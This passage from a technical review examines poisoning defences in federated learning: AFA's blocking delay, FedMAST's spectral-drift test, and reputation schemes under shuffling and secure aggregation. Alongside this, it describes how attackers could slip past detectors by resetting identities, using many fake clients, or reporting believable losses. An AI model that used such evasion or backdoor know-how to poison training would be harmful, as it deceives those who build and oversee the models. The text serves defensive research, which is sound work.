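According to the paper, AFA needs at least five rounds to block a bad client, and many entries in the table are exactly 5.0. But under the blocking rule, the sixth bad update is the first that can trigger a block. After five bad updates and no good ones, the record is Beta(3, 8), which gives a 94.5% probability that the client sends good updates less than half of the time, just short of the 95% threshold. After six, the probability is 96.7%.

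The researchers may have counted rounds from zero, in which case a client that starts poisoning in round 1 and is blocked in round 6 has a delay of τ − ν = 5 but has sent six updates. Or the tests may have used slightly different settings. With a starting record of Beta(2, 2), for example, five bad updates would be enough to block a client. The paper also gives the threshold as 0.5 in one place and 0.95 elsewhere, but a threshold of 0.5 would block a client after its first bad update, so it cannot explain the table. This one-round discrepancy shows why a paper that reports a delay should state whether the first poisoned round counts as 0 or 1.

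The choice of settings has a larger effect in other conditions:

- **A good record before the attack.** If a client sends 20 good updates first, AFA needs 33 bad ones in a row to block it. The tests appear to have used clients that were bad from the start, which is the fastest case.
- **Missed updates.** If the filter accepts one of the attacker's updates, AFA needs seven bad updates instead of six, so the attacker takes part in eight rounds. An attacker whose updates pass the filter more than half of the time will usually never be blocked.
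- **Sampling.** AFA leaves a client's record unchanged in rounds it does not join. At 10% participation, the sixth update arrives about 50 rounds after the first.

Exposure may still be low in all these cases, because the filter discards each bad update it recognises, even if the server has not blocked the sender. For AFA, the delay mainly measures wasted communication, and the harm depends on the bad updates that the filter misses.

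The table does not include the share of honest clients that AFA blocked. Some honest clients could be blocked, because AFA would eventually block clients like the five honest ones that the filter of Subramanian and colleagues rejected more often than not. Muñoz-González and colleagues also left backdoor attacks for future work. Most newer defences, including that of Subramanian and colleagues, are built to stop these attacks.

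### Detectors need to recognise returning clients

To count how often a client takes part, the server has to know which updates came from that client. FedMAST, the defence of Subramanian and colleagues, requires each client to keep the same identifier, which can be a pseudonym, throughout training. One of the several kinds of evidence FedMAST uses, spectral drift, tracks small changes in the structure of a client's updates over time and can flag a client only after five appearances.

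Spectral drift was the decisive evidence against LGA, a backdoor attack that keeps malicious updates close to the direction of honest ones. It flagged 89% of the malicious updates, and no other kind of evidence flagged more than 1.8%. Without it, the share of malicious updates that FedMAST rejected fell from 99.7% to 29.6%.

The tests used 100 clients with ten per round, so the five-appearance rule matches the example of the theorem above. An ordinary client would reach its fifth appearance in round 50 on average. The rule also stays off until at least five clients have appeared five times, which would take until about round 21 under random sampling. But the researchers fixed the number of attackers in each round, at three for LGA. If the same three took part every time, they reached five appearances by round 5. Such a simulation would greatly understate the delay for attackers that the server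 picks at random.

A defence can detect some attacks without a long record. In another test, the attacker began in round 1, so FedMAST had no earlier history to compare with. It accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, its warm-up period, and the backdoor's success rate reached about 20%. From round 3 on, it rejected all 98 remaining malicious updates. Simple attacks like this one can be detected from the shape of a single update, whereas attacks like LGA have to be followed over time.

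An attacker can therefore avoid the slower spectral test by rejoining under a new name after every four appearances. Subramanian and colleagues did not test clients that reset their identity or attackers who create many fake clients.

An attacker who switches identities also distorts the measured delay. Suppose an attacker uses five identities in turn, dropping each of the first four after 10 rounds, and the detector catches the fifth after 8. Measured per identity, this gives one detection with a delay of 8 rounds and four censored clients, although the attacker has been poisoning the model for 48 rounds. In a simulation, the researcher knows which identities belong to the same attacker and should measure the delay per attacker as well as per identity. The operator of a live system usually lacks this information.

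When the clients are phones, the server usually has no client identifiers. Even if it did, a phone's record might be of little use. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) warns that information kept from a phone's last appearance is likely to be out of date by the next one. A suspicion score would have this problem because it would describe how the phone behaved with a much older model. The server may not know the total number of clients either, so it may not know what share of the attackers it has caught.

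In the shuffle model of differential privacy, clients add noise to their updates and an intermediary mixes them so that the server cannot tell who sent which. *RAIN* (2026) argues that this defeats existing defences because the noise hides the differences between updates, and the mixing breaks the link between a client's updates in different rounds, which reputation scores depend on. RAIN itself uses neither kind of evidence. The server can never name a client under such a scheme, so researchers can measure only the time to a general alarm and the number of poisoned updates, not the time until a client is named.

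### When the server sees only the average

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, so the server learns only the combined result. The server can still know who took part in a round, but it has to compare rounds to find an attacker.

Suppose the server can tell perfectly whether a round's average contains poison, and clears every client that took part in a clean round. With 100 clients, 20 per round and one attacker who poisons whenever selected, the average number of honest clients still under suspicion falls below one after about 26 rounds. With five such attackers, this takes about 65 rounds, because only 32% of rounds are clean. A server that could check each update individually with the same accuracy would catch each attacker at its first poisoned update.

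A real test of the average would not be perfect, because averaging dilutes the evidence. If one client's update shifts by one standard deviation, the average of 20 updates shifts by only a twentieth of that, while the noise shrinks by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The shift relative to the noise is therefore 0.22 instead of 1, and the evidence per round is a twentieth as large. With an ARL of 1,000, the simple delay formula gives about 276 rounds instead of 14, even if the attacker takes part in every round. The resulting alarm would not identify which client is the attacker.

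*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) presents a defence that works under these conditions. At the start of each round, the selected clients test the current model on their own data and send back their losses. The server uses these losses to estimate whether the previous round made the model better or worse, and adjusts the reputations of the clients that took part in that round. It then has the clients with the highest reputations train the model.

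Since the server evaluates only the combined model, it cannot identify which participant caused the damage. An attacker in a group of 20 can lower the reputations of 19 honest clients along with its own. The attacker's reputation will stand out only after it has taken part in several different groups, so mixing the groups often should shorten the delay. If the server keeps choosing the same clients because of their high reputations, the groups mix less.

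The server also has to rely on the losses that clients report. The detector in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* can expose a client whose reported loss suddenly jumps. A client that sends poisoned updates but reports a believable loss would show no such jump, and with secure aggregation the server could not inspect that client's update.
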